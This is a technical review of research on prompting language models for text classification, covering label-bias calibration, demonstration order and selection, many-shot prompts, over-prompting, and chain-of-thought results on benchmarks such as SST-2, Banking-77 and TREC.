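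Batch calibration's weakness is that it assumes the classes are about equally common. In a set with 900 positive reviews and 100 negative ones, a high average score for "positive" is mostly correct, and subtracting it pushes correct "positive" answers toward "negative". When Seleznyov and colleagues reduced their test sets so that one class made up 90% of each, batch calibration's performance fell more than that of any other method.

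## Experiments on label descriptions and the choice and order of examples

Label-bias correction dates from the first years of few-shot prompting, when researchers found that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on which demonstrations a prompt contained and in what order. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested every order of ten random sets of four labelled sentences from SST-2, the film-review benchmark, on a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights. Reordering the demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best results of the time. With only two demonstrations, accuracy was 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one and 51.3% when the same two reviews were swapped.

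Much of this came from bias towards certain labels regardless of the text. GPT-3 more often predicted labels that were frequent in the prompt (majority-label bias) or appeared near its end (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias: after three positive demonstrations and one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. It also more often predicted label words that are common in ordinary text. On DBPedia, a benchmark with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Majority-label bias explains why accuracy can be lower with one demonstration than with none, since the model often repeats that demonstration's label. On DBPedia, the first demonstration lowered the smaller GPT-3's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.

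Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied the order of examples on 11 classification benchmarks, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Most prompts had four examples, which can be ordered in 24 ways. Results varied less with larger models, but only on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation across prompts was 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 points on Subj, a benchmark for separating subjective from objective sentences.

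An order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. When Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion GPT-3 models had a correlation of 0.05. As with prompt formats, giving two models the same order does not guarantee a fair comparison.

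### Dividing by the answer to an empty input

Zhao and colleagues' correction assumes that a text with no content should not make one label more likely than another. For example, when the film-review prompt contains its demonstrations but no new review, the model might give positive a probability of 0.7 and negative 0.3. If a real review is then added and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, option scoring would label it positive.

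The correction divides each probability by the one for the empty input, which gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 for positive and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333 for negative. Dividing both by their sum, 2.190, turns them back into probabilities of about 0.39 and 0.61. The label flips to negative, because the review made "positive" less likely than it had been with no review at all. In general, for a label $y$ with probability $p_y$ for the text and $p_y^{\text{empty}}$ for the empty input, the corrected probability is

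$$q_y = \frac{p_y / p_y^{\text{empty}}}{\sum_{k} p_k / p_k^{\text{empty}}}$$

With two classes, this correction moves the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews positive at a threshold of 0.5, although a threshold of 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. For one-token labels, the correction chooses the same label as mutual-information normalization. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends label-bias correction to labels of several tokens, which most earlier methods did not cover.

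Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs: "N/A", a mask token and an empty string. The table gives the mean accuracy of the largest GPT-3 over five random sets of four demonstrations, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Benchmark | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| TREC (6 types of question) | 60.2 (7.6) | 69.7 (1.4) |
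| CB (does one text imply another? 3 classes) | 45.2 (19.4) | 60.7 (6.7) |
| RTE (the same task, 2 classes) | 58.7 (11.9) | 60.4 (8.1) |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 84.6 (5.8) | 86.9 (4.0) |

The gains were larger where the model had been doing worse. Zhao and colleagues did not balance the labels of their demonstrations, so some of the benefit came from correcting that imbalance. The choice of empty input also matters. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% uncorrected, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues chose their three empty inputs because the combination did best on AG News, so the method used some labelled data.

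When Lu and colleagues applied the correction to the largest GPT-2 with two demonstrations, accuracy rose a great deal but still varied widely with the order of the demonstrations. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, so Lu and colleagues used this bias to find better orders without labelled data. They had the model write its own sample texts, classified those texts with the demonstrations in each order, and kept the four orders whose predictions were spread most evenly over the classes. On SST-2, this raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for the four orders that were actually best. Like batch calibration, the method assumes that the classes are about equally common.

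### Retests on newer models

Order still matters in newer models, though usually much less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, the smallest model of the GPT-5 series. For each benchmark they drew ten sets of demonstrations and tried each set in ten orders. On average, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten orders typically scores about 6 points above the worst. GPT-5 nano was no more stable than the open models, with standard deviations of 2.3 points for order and 2.0 points for the choice of demonstrations.

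Li and colleagues conclude that the order of demonstrations matters about as much as the choice of demonstrations, but the two effects may differ more than the figures suggest. Each test set had 500 texts. If exactly one of two equally good orders led to the right answer on 10% of those texts, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. Both figures include this kind of noise, which brings them closer together.

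Researchers can use labelled data to find a good order for the examples. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on a development set and kept the best one. On classification, it reached about 99% of the accuracy of the order that was best on the test set. They needed around 250 labelled texts, which should count towards the label budget because they could have been used as extra demonstrations or training data.

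*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) retests majority-label bias in the extreme case where every demonstration has the same label. In the main task, a model reads a phrase such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". Liu used six base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, with up to 8 billion parameters. After eight demonstrations labelled "cat", no model got more than 12% of the dog phrases right, and four got none right. With balanced demonstrations, they got 51 to 86% right.

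In Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six models, accuracy on the dog phrases fell suddenly from 42% after seven "cat" demonstrations and one "dog" demonstration to 0% after eight "cat" demonstrations. Label-bias correction left a gap of 40 points between one-sided and balanced prompts. Using the chat format that a model was trained on narrowed the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the benefit varied between model families.

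These tasks were small, with ten test phrases per class, and eight "cat" answers in a row are fair evidence that the answer is always "cat". Still, the models usually answered correctly without demonstrations, so the one-sided prompts made them less accurate.

Recent small models therefore still show majority-label bias and sensitivity to example order. The evidence on recency is less direct, because Li and colleagues measured the overall effect of order, not the specific effect of the last label. Neither experiment was designed to measure the preference for common label words, and neither included a top commercial model.

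### Choosing demonstrations by similarity

Many systems choose new demonstrations for each text they classify. They convert the text and every labelled example into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and add the examples with the most similar embeddings to the prompt. For "Slow to start, but the last hour is a joy", this might retrieve other reviews that begin with a complaint and end with praise, which are probably more useful than one-sided reviews. An older method, BM25, scores examples by the words they share with the text.

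Similar texts often have the same label, so retrieval tends to produce the lopsided prompts that Liu studied, which help if the shared label is correct but hurt otherwise. *Learn to Select* (2025) tries to make the shared label correct more often by comparing label distributions as well as text similarity, which favours demonstrations whose labels suit the new text. It reports the best results to date on seven classification benchmarks. But if most of the selected demonstrations already have the correct label, a model will score well just by copying the most common label in its prompt. Predicting the majority label of the retrieved examples without the LLM would be a useful check.

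Correcting label bias also takes more computation with retrieval. Each text has its own demonstrations, so the bias differs from prompt to prompt, and measuring it with three empty inputs means running the model four times per text instead of once. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) attempts to correct for changing demonstrations without the extra runs.

Retrieving different demonstrations for each text also takes more computation when prompts are long, because the computer can't process the demonstrations once and reuse the result. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for one good set to use with every text. The method first trains a few added input vectors on the task, using a small model. For each training example, it records the gradient, the direction in which that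 example would change the vectors. It then searches for a small set of examples whose average gradient is close to that of the whole training set, so that the small set would have roughly the same effect as all the data.

Sets of demonstrations chosen this way beat random ones by an average of about 4% on Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and by about 2% on five commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The tests covered nine datasets, only some of them for classification, and prompts with 4 to 128 demonstrations. The two methods did not use the same number of labels, because this method needs them for the entire training set (8,544 sentences in one of the sentiment benchmarks), while random selection needs them only for the examples in the prompt.

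### Descriptions, notes and examples in every combination

A prompt can convey what the labels mean through demonstrations or explicit descriptions. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) compared the two approaches on political texts, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the first task, the models sorted the titles of US congressional bills into 21 policy topics, plus a class for private bills, which benefit named individuals. In the second, they labelled survey answers about the country's most important problem as emotional or neutral.

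The researchers tested all eight combinations of three optional additions to a basic prompt: a description of each label, short notes on the task, and examples. They also varied the batch size, the number of texts in one request, from 1 to 1,000 for bills and from 1 to 300 for survey answers. The table gives weighted F1 scores for one text per request. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size, so rare topics count for less than in macro-F1.

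| Added to the basic prompt | Bills, GPT-4o | Bills, Gemini | Survey, GPT-4o | Survey, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.2 | 71.1 | 74.5 | 49.4 |
| Examples | 70.5 | 72.7 | 89.4 | 77.0 |
| Notes | 73.2 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 67.1 |
| Descriptions | 75.3 | 75.7 | 88.5 | 73.3 |
| Notes and examples | 72.6 | 75.0 | 87.9 | 75.5 |
| Descriptions and examples | 74.6 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 83.6 |
| Descriptions and notes | 75.6 | 77.7 | 87.7 | 80.4 |
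| All three | 76.1 | 77.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 |

In every column, most of the total gain comes from the best single addition, which is the descriptions for bills and the examples for survey answers. This fits the tasks, since two example titles per topic can't show the boundary between topics such as labor and social welfare, but a few sample answers can show how much feeling counts as "emotional".

Adding more to the prompt sometimes lowered the score. GPT-4o did slightly worse on bills with descriptions and examples than with descriptions alone, and on survey answers no other prompt scored higher than examples alone. Differences of less than a point may be due to chance, especially since Gunes and colleagues found that identical requests could return different labels even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Losses were larger in big batches. With 300 survey answers per request,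 Gemini scored 88.2 with the basic prompt and 83.4 with all three additions.

The notes for bills show that instructions can supply information that general ability cannot. The models often labelled bills about abortion "health", which is a sensible reading of that label. The project that created the labels files these bills under civil rights, so the researchers added a note saying so. No model, however capable, could infer this annotation convention, a rule the annotators followed, from the label names.

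These rules affected GPT-4o's scores on individual topics. When Gunes and colleagues added only the notes, the share of civil rights bills that GPT-4o found rose from 47.9% to 55.3%. Another note assigned veterans' affairs to defense, and the share of defense bills that GPT-4o found rose from 48.8% to 80.1%. But the share of transportation bills it found fell from 71.9% to 54.9%, probably because the notes put interstate highways under public lands. The label descriptions list highway construction under transportation, so a prompt with both the notes and the descriptions gives contradictory instructions about highways.

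The notes also drew on labelled data. The researchers wrote the bill notes partly in response to errors in small trials. In the survey note, they told the model that about 75% of the answers should be neutral, an estimate from a sample they had labelled by hand, and that it should aim for a similar share. This note raised Gemini's score by 18 points with one answer per request.

### Many texts in one request

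Gemini's lowest score was 49.4, with an accuracy of 48.6%, when it was given one survey answer per request. If about 75% of the answers were neutral, labelling every answer neutral would have been about 75% accurate. The scores are consistent with Gemini finding about 90% of the emotional answers but also labelling two-thirds of the neutral ones emotional. With the same basic prompt, the score rose to 76.7 with 10 answers per request and 87.5 with 100. This is probably because Gemini can compare the answers within a batch, so only the more heated ones stand out.

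GPT-4o also improved with larger batches when it had only the basic prompt, from 74.5 with one answer to 82.5 with 300. With label descriptions, its score instead fell from 88.5 to 79.6. Batch size mattered less on bills. GPT-4o did better with ten titles per request than with one in all eight combinations, by up to 1.7 points, while Gemini did slightly worse in six of the eight. Gemini failed most clearly when it received 1,000 titles along with the label descriptions, scoring 69.3, compared with 75.7 for one title at a time.

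Batching also costs less, because the instructions are sent only once per request. The full bills prompt is much longer than a title, so sending ten titles together cuts the input by about 90%. However, a text's label may depend on which other texts are in the batch, so papers should report the batch size with their scores.

### Words and letters as labels

The wording of class labels can affect performance even when the rest of the prompt stays the same. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, models classified sentences as arguing for a topic such as nuclear energy, arguing against it, or making no argument. Two of the prompts were nearly identical, but one used the labels "For", "Against" and "No argument" and the other used "F", "A" and "N".

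GPT-5.2 averaged 80.0% with words and 78.5% with letters across eight topics, and scored higher with words on every one. Llama-3.1-70B dropped more with letters, from 73.3% to 69.6% on average and by 14 points on gun laws. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, letters made no real difference (79.9% and 80.2%). Words are the safer choice, but the advantage is small in the stronger models.

The study itself reports a larger advantage for words because it averages in another prompt that used letters, with which GPT-5.2 scored only 73.5%. But that prompt also called every sentence an "argument", replaced "no argument" with "neutral", and stated a more specific position, such as "Abortion should be fully accessible." The annotators had used the third class for sentences that were not arguments, which are not necessarily neutral.

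## From a few examples to thousands in the prompt

GPT-3's small context window limited how many demonstrations a prompt could hold. Many newer models accept 100,000 tokens or more, enough for the whole training set of some classification benchmarks. Researchers call prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations many-shot. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured how accuracy changes as the number of demonstrations grows from one to 2,000.

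### Accuracy with up to 2,000 demonstrations

The study used five classification benchmarks. TREC sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a person or a place, and TREC-fine sorts the same questions into narrower classes. The other three sort text by intent, meaning what a user wants. NLU contains requests to a voice assistant, Banking-77 contains questions to a bank, and Clinic-150 covers 150 intents from ten areas, plus a class for anything else.

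Bertsch and colleagues mainly tested models with about 7 billion weights: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and three versions of Llama-2 with context windows of about 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. The prompts contained texts and labels but no instruction. The software blocked every token that could not lead to a valid label. Accuracy is the average over ten random sets of demonstrations, on 250 test texts. The table shows Llama-2's accuracy when each window was filled with random demonstrations, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

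| Benchmark | Classes | 4,000-token window | 32,000-token window | 80,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 80.5% (140) | 93.1% (1,129) | 90.0% (2,000) |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% (131) | 75.1% (1,056) | 77.2% (2,000) |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9% (162) | 85.0% (1,309) | 86.9% (2,000) |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% (100) | 82.4% (838) | 88.0% (1,750) |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% (145) | 84.4% (1,169) | 89.3% (2,000) |

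The three versions differ in long-text training as well as window size, but they performed similarly on short prompts, so the extra demonstrations probably account for most of the gains. The 80,000-token version improved by an average of 36.8 points when given 1,000 demonstrations instead of 10. On Banking-77, it scored 80.0% with 500 demonstrations and 88.0% with 1,750.

### Why more classes need more examples

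In a two-class task, ten random demonstrations will usually show each class several times. With 150 classes, ten demonstrations leave at least 140 classes without an example. If $C$ classes are equally common and a researcher draws $k$ demonstrations at random, the expected number of classes without an example is

$$C\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^k$$

If demonstrations are drawn at random from 150 equally likely classes, the number of classes without a demonstration is on average about 140 after 10 demonstrations, 77 after 100, 5 after 500 and 0.2 after 1,000. Accuracy on such a benchmark can therefore keep rising at prompt lengths where accuracy on a two-class task would improve little.

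Bertsch and colleagues recorded the smallest number of demonstrations at which each model reached 95% of its best accuracy. For the 80,000-token Llama-2, this was 75 on TREC, 500 on both TREC-fine and NLU, 750 on Banking-77 and 1,000 on Clinic-150. These totals work out to roughly 7 to 13 demonstrations per class, a much narrower range.

To check whether the number of classes was responsible, they removed half of the classes at random. The 95% point then moved from 50% of the context window to 23% on Clinic-150, and from 43% to 29% on Banking-77. But it came slightly later on TREC-fine and NLU, so other properties of a benchmark must matter too, perhaps including how easily its classes are confused.

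In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) found a similar difference between two versions of one problem. Their texts were Twitter posts and search results, many of which promoted illegal goods or services. One task was to separate illicit texts from benign ones. The other was to sort the texts into 13 classes, made up of a benign class and 12 kinds of illicit promotion, such as gambling and weapons. With randomly chosen demonstrations, scores for most of the small open models they tested levelled off at 16 to 32 demonstrations in the two-class task. In the 13-class task, scores were still rising at 128 demonstrations, the largest number tested, or about ten per class.

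Larger models also benefit from longer prompts. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, introduced ManyICLBench, a benchmark for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11 open models with 3.8 to 123 billion parameters. Classification scores generally rose with prompt length up to 64,000 tokens, while translation and many reasoning tasks showed no clear trend.

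### What the examples teach

Demonstrations can convey the answer format, the labels, how common each class is, and where the annotators drew the boundaries between classes. One example may be enough to show the format. If the prompt doesn't list the labels, showing them all takes at least one example per class.

In their main experiments, Bertsch and colleagues let models output only valid labels, so most of the gains must have come from something other than format and label names. They lifted this restriction for two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and gave them 50 to 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150. Accuracy levelled off early, but the number of invalid labels kept falling. Some of the benefit therefore came from learning the label names, which a list in the prompt would probably have supplied in fewer tokens.

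Random demonstrations also show how common each class is. If 90% of the training reviews are positive, about nine out of ten random demonstrations will be positive, and majority-label bias will push the model's predictions toward positive. This helps if the test set has the same proportions and hurts if it doesn't. A prompt with the same number of demonstrations for each class doesn't show how common the classes are.

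To test whether models learn class boundaries from the examples, Wu and colleagues swapped the labels "illicit" and "benign" or replaced them with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1. With fewer than 16 demonstrations, Mistral-7B did worse with these labels than with the normal ones. From 32 demonstrations on, it did about as well, which means it had learned from the examples what the labels stood for. In the 13-class task, it did much worse with symbols than with meaningful names at every number of demonstrations, so the examples could not replace what the model already knew about a word like "gambling". Removing the labels from 32 demonstrations raised the share of benign texts it flagged as illicit from 8% to 42%.

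### Retrieval inside and outside the model

Choosing demonstrations by similarity helps less when the prompt is long. On Banking-77, Bertsch and colleagues found that BM25 retrieval raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Reusing one random set for every text also takes less computation per demonstration.

Retrieval still gave higher accuracy in most cases. The original Llama-2 scored 92.4% on Banking-77 with about 100 retrieved demonstrations, more than the 80,000-token version did with 1,750 random ones. However, the retriever selected from a training set of about 10,000 labelled texts, so the method with the shorter prompt used more labelled data.

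These results suggest that a model with a long prompt does much of the retrieval itself. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by restricting attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens when processing later ones. They divided 500 Banking-77 demonstrations into blocks of 50. Each demonstration could attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt, but the text to be classified could attend to all 500. Accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 80.0% without the restriction. The model therefore gained little from relating distant demonstrations to each other, and most of the benefit came from having more examples available when it processed the new text.

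Zou and colleagues found further evidence for this by removing either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the test text or the 10% least similar. They compared the resulting scores at seven prompt lengths $l$, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

$$\text{sample learning ratio} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l}\frac{S_l^{\text{least}}}{S_l^{\text{most}}}$$

Here $S_l^{\text{least}}$ is the score without the least similar demonstrations and $S_l^{\text{most}}$ is the score without the most similar ones. A ratio of 1 means similar examples matter no more than others. The ratio was well above 1 for most of the classification benchmarks and close to 1 for most other tasks. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so missing labels cannot explain it.

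### Shuffling and grouping

The order of demonstrations can change accuracy greatly in short prompts but matters less in long ones. On all five of Bertsch and colleagues' benchmarks, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. In Wu and colleagues' two-class task, the standard deviation of F1 across orders fell from 4.8 points with 8 demonstrations to 0.6 with 64, but in their 13-class task it stayed between 1.3 and 1.9 points.

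Grouping demonstrations by label is much more harmful. It makes little difference with few demonstrations and many classes, because most classes then have no more than one example. But with 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150, grouping lowered the accuracy of the 32,000-token Llama-2 by 25.7 points. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a demonstration is more useful when examples with other labels are nearby. Wu and colleagues also found that grouping lowered accuracy with 32 or more demonstrations. They found direct evidence of recency bias too, as Mistral-7B flagged more benign texts when the illicit examples came last. Training files often list examples class by class, so researchers should shuffle them before copying them into a prompt.

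### Fine-tuning on the same benchmarks

A few hundred labelled texts are also enough to fine-tune a model. Bertsch and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with a classification head, updating either all of its weights or only LoRA's added matrices. With few examples, prompting generally did better than LoRA. On most benchmarks, LoRA never beat the best long prompt, even with more data. Full fine-tuning usually gave the highest accuracy, but only with far more examples than a prompt could hold. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples, probably because the head had to learn 151 classes from a few examples of each.

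The researchers saved the model after each of 30 passes through the training data and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the test set. This inflates the fine-tuning scores, so the cases where prompting won are more convincing than those where it lost. But they chose the training settings using only Banking-77, and other settings might have worked better on other datasets. Bertsch and colleagues also note that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000, because a long prompt adds computation for every text.

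Wu and colleagues report a larger advantage for prompting. With 200 demonstrations, Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.943 in the two-class task, close to the 0.952 that LoRA reached with 4,480 training examples. They say this used 22 times fewer labelled examples, but they retrieved a separate set of 200 demonstrations from the training set for each text, so the whole training set had to be labelled. The comparison is fairer when the demonstrations are chosen at random. Prompting with 32 to 64 random demonstrations did about as well as LoRA with 280 to 560 training examples, so it still needed substantially fewer labels.

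### Over-prompting

Bertsch and colleagues found no benchmark where more demonstrations clearly lowered accuracy. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) did find such declines in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, and call them over-prompting. They tested seven models on classifying software requirements, using up to 160 demonstrations that shared words with the text being classified. In one task, the models separated functional requirements (what the software should do) from non-functional ones (such as speed or security). On the larger of two datasets, the performance of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B peaked at about 5 to 20 demonstrations and then gradually declined. Llama-3.2-3B's performance declined from the start, DeepSeek-V3's levelled off, and Mistral-7B's kept improving.

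In a task with 12 classes, the two Llama models and Gemma declined sharply. The GPT models did not drop significantly, and DeepSeek-V3 improved between 120 and 160 demonstrations. Some of the decline came from failing to follow the answer format, since Llama-3.2-3B often assigned several classes to one requirement. Restricting the output to valid labels, as Bertsch and colleagues did, would have prevented this. The 12-class dataset also has only about 600 requirements, so small changes between demonstration counts may be noise.

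Zou and colleagues observed performance declines with much longer prompts. On a group of mostly classification tasks, the Mistral and Jamba models got worse beyond 32,000 tokens, which is more than 1,000 demonstrations for Banking-77. The Llama 3.1 models got worse beyond 64,000 tokens, while the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 kept improving. Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-70B had some of the largest declines, so larger model size did not prevent them.

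The evidence for declines after just one or two demonstrations is weaker. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested five models on AG News, which has four topics. Llama 3.3 70B's macro-F1 fell from 0.907 with no demonstrations to 0.635 with two, then recovered to 0.785 with five. Llama 4 Scout's fell from 0.877 with none to 0.695 with one. But they used only 200 test texts and, for each number of demonstrations, a single set ordered by class. One or two demonstrations cover at most half of the topics, so majority-label and recency bias could explain much of the drop.

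The scoring in that study is also doubtful. Dwivedi and Soni say their first parser missed labels inside longer replies, yet the code in their paper would find a label anywhere in a reply. Their example of such a reply is longer than the 20 tokens the models were allowed to generate. On the same test texts, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher with eight demonstrations than with none.

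Over-prompting can therefore occur in classification, but the number of demonstrations at which it starts varies widely between models, and some models showed no decline in the range tested. The declines were clearest in small models whose output was not restricted to the label set, and in prompts of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Demonstrations for reasoning models

Some developers advise against giving demonstrations to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain-of-thought before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) state, without giving figures, that few-shot prompting consistently made their model worse, and they recommend zero-shot prompts. But OpenAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, suggests trying a prompt without examples first, then adding a few if the output has more complex requirements.

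Much of the evidence for this advice comes from mathematics and other reasoning tasks. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to similar problems. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models sometimes treated the new problem as if it were the example and copied the example's steps. On the reasoning tests in *Absurd World* (2026), the accuracy of a later version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% without examples to 88–98% with them.

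Copying from a similar example is risky in mathematics, where one changed condition can change the answer, but it is often right in classification because similar texts tend to have the same label. Huang and Wang (2025) tested the effect directly in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, using about 550 Amazon reviews with five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Their demonstrations contained labels but no reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

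| Demonstrations | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 81.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 did better with every number of demonstrations tested than with none. Four smaller reasoning models derived from it also did better with ten or more demonstrations than with none. Demonstrations may be especially useful here because the label names do not specify the boundary between "positive" and "strongly positive".

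The drop in performance after 30 demonstrations is weak evidence of over-prompting. Huang and Wang tested only one set of demonstrations of each size, and the models' settings allowed some randomness in their answers. Both models received the same sets and both did worse with 50 demonstrations than with 40, so the set of 50 may have been less helpful. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and stronger reasoning models may gain less from examples. Still, these results are no reason to rule out demonstrations when using a reasoning model to classify text.

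### Comparing two models at one shot count

DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4o by 12 points with 30 demonstrations, ties it with 40, and leads by 1 point with 50. A study that tested only one of these numbers could have reported a clear win or no difference. Either result would be useful to someone planning to use that exact prompt, but it would not show which model is better when each has the number of demonstrations that suits it best. Showing which model gains more from examples would also require a zero-shot score for each.

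A low zero-shot score can also reflect a problem with the answer format. In Dwivedi and Soni's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 with no demonstrations, far below GPT-4o-mini's 0.845. With one demonstration, it scored 0.865, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 0.825. A single demonstration shows only one of the four topics, so it probably taught the model more about how to answer than about how to tell the topics apart.

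Using the same number of demonstrations on every benchmark also creates unequal conditions. Ten demonstrations provide about five examples per class in a two-class task, but on Banking-77 they leave at least 67 of the 77 classes without any. An average ten-shot score over both benchmarks therefore mixes a test of learning from examples with a test that depends mostly on what the model already knows about the label names.

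## Reasoning before answering, tested on five classification datasets

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A cleaner test gives one model the same texts twice, asking once for a direct answer and once for chain-of-thought. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 such comparisons from 110 papers. On average, chain-of-thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without.

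Sprague and colleagues found much the same in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They argue that writing out steps mainly helps a model calculate and keep track of intermediate results. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Deciding whether a film review is positive involves few intermediate results. The exceptions they list outside mathematics and logic include a moral test that poses two questions at once and a task about legal arguments.

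The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested newer models on classification alone.

### Direct answers and six kinds of reasoning

The researchers call two of the benchmark's five datasets objective tasks, AG News (four news topics) and TREC (six question types). They call the other three subjective, SST-2 (film reviews), SemEval-2018 (irony in tweets) and iSarcasmEval (sarcasm in tweets). All prompts in the main experiment were zero-shot. They listed the labels without defining them and asked for a reply in the form "Answer:" followed by a label. For chain-of-thought, the prompt also included "Let's think step by step."

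Voting, or self-consistency, samples several chains for the same text and returns the most common label. If each chain has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. At 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random errors but reinforces a model's consistent mistakes.

In tree search, or tree-of-thought, the model writes several partial lines of reasoning, scores them, extends the promising ones and takes its label from the best branch. For the film review, one branch might start from "slow" and another from "a joy". The other three strategies are graph-of-thought, which also lets branches merge; bagging of cues, which combines several separate short readings of the text; and long chain-of-thought, which allows up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512.

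Guo and colleagues report averages over five runs at a temperature of 0.9, which makes the output fairly random, but some of their figures don't fit this description. Five runs on TREC's 500 questions would give a mean accuracy that is a multiple of 0.04%, but one of the means is 86.27%, which fits three runs. All of GPT-5.2's results with voting, tree search and graph-of-thought have a standard deviation of exactly zero, which probably means a single run. The paper lists 7,600 test articles for AG News, but GPT-5.2's direct answers used only about 39,000 tokens there, including the input, which would be about 5 per article. A test set of about 500 articles is more plausible, and a 1-point difference would then be five articles.

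### Chain-of-thought on small and large models

With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 rose from 82.75 to 86.73 on AG News and fell from 85.35 to 84.02 on TREC. (The paper's text often gives relative changes, so the AG News rise of 4 points appears there as 4.81%.) The other three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, also improved on AG News and got worse on TREC, where Llama lost 11 points. On irony, Llama fell from 70.19 to 61.97, while Qwen3-8B rose from 44.02 to 66.07.

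Some of the errors on TREC look like disagreements about what the labels mean. Annotators labeled "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as "human", and the model gave that answer without chain-of-thought but switched to "description" with it. "Description" is a reasonable reading of the question, and the model can't deduce an annotation convention that the prompt leaves out.

Adding four demonstrations to the prompt reversed which method scored higher on TREC and AG News. On TREC, direct answering led by 6 points in the zero-shot test, but with demonstrations Qwen3-8B scored 85.92 with chain-of-thought and 78.33 without. On AG News, chain-of-thought led in the zero-shot test, but direct answering led by 1 point with demonstrations. A zero-shot comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether reasoning will help when the prompt contains examples.

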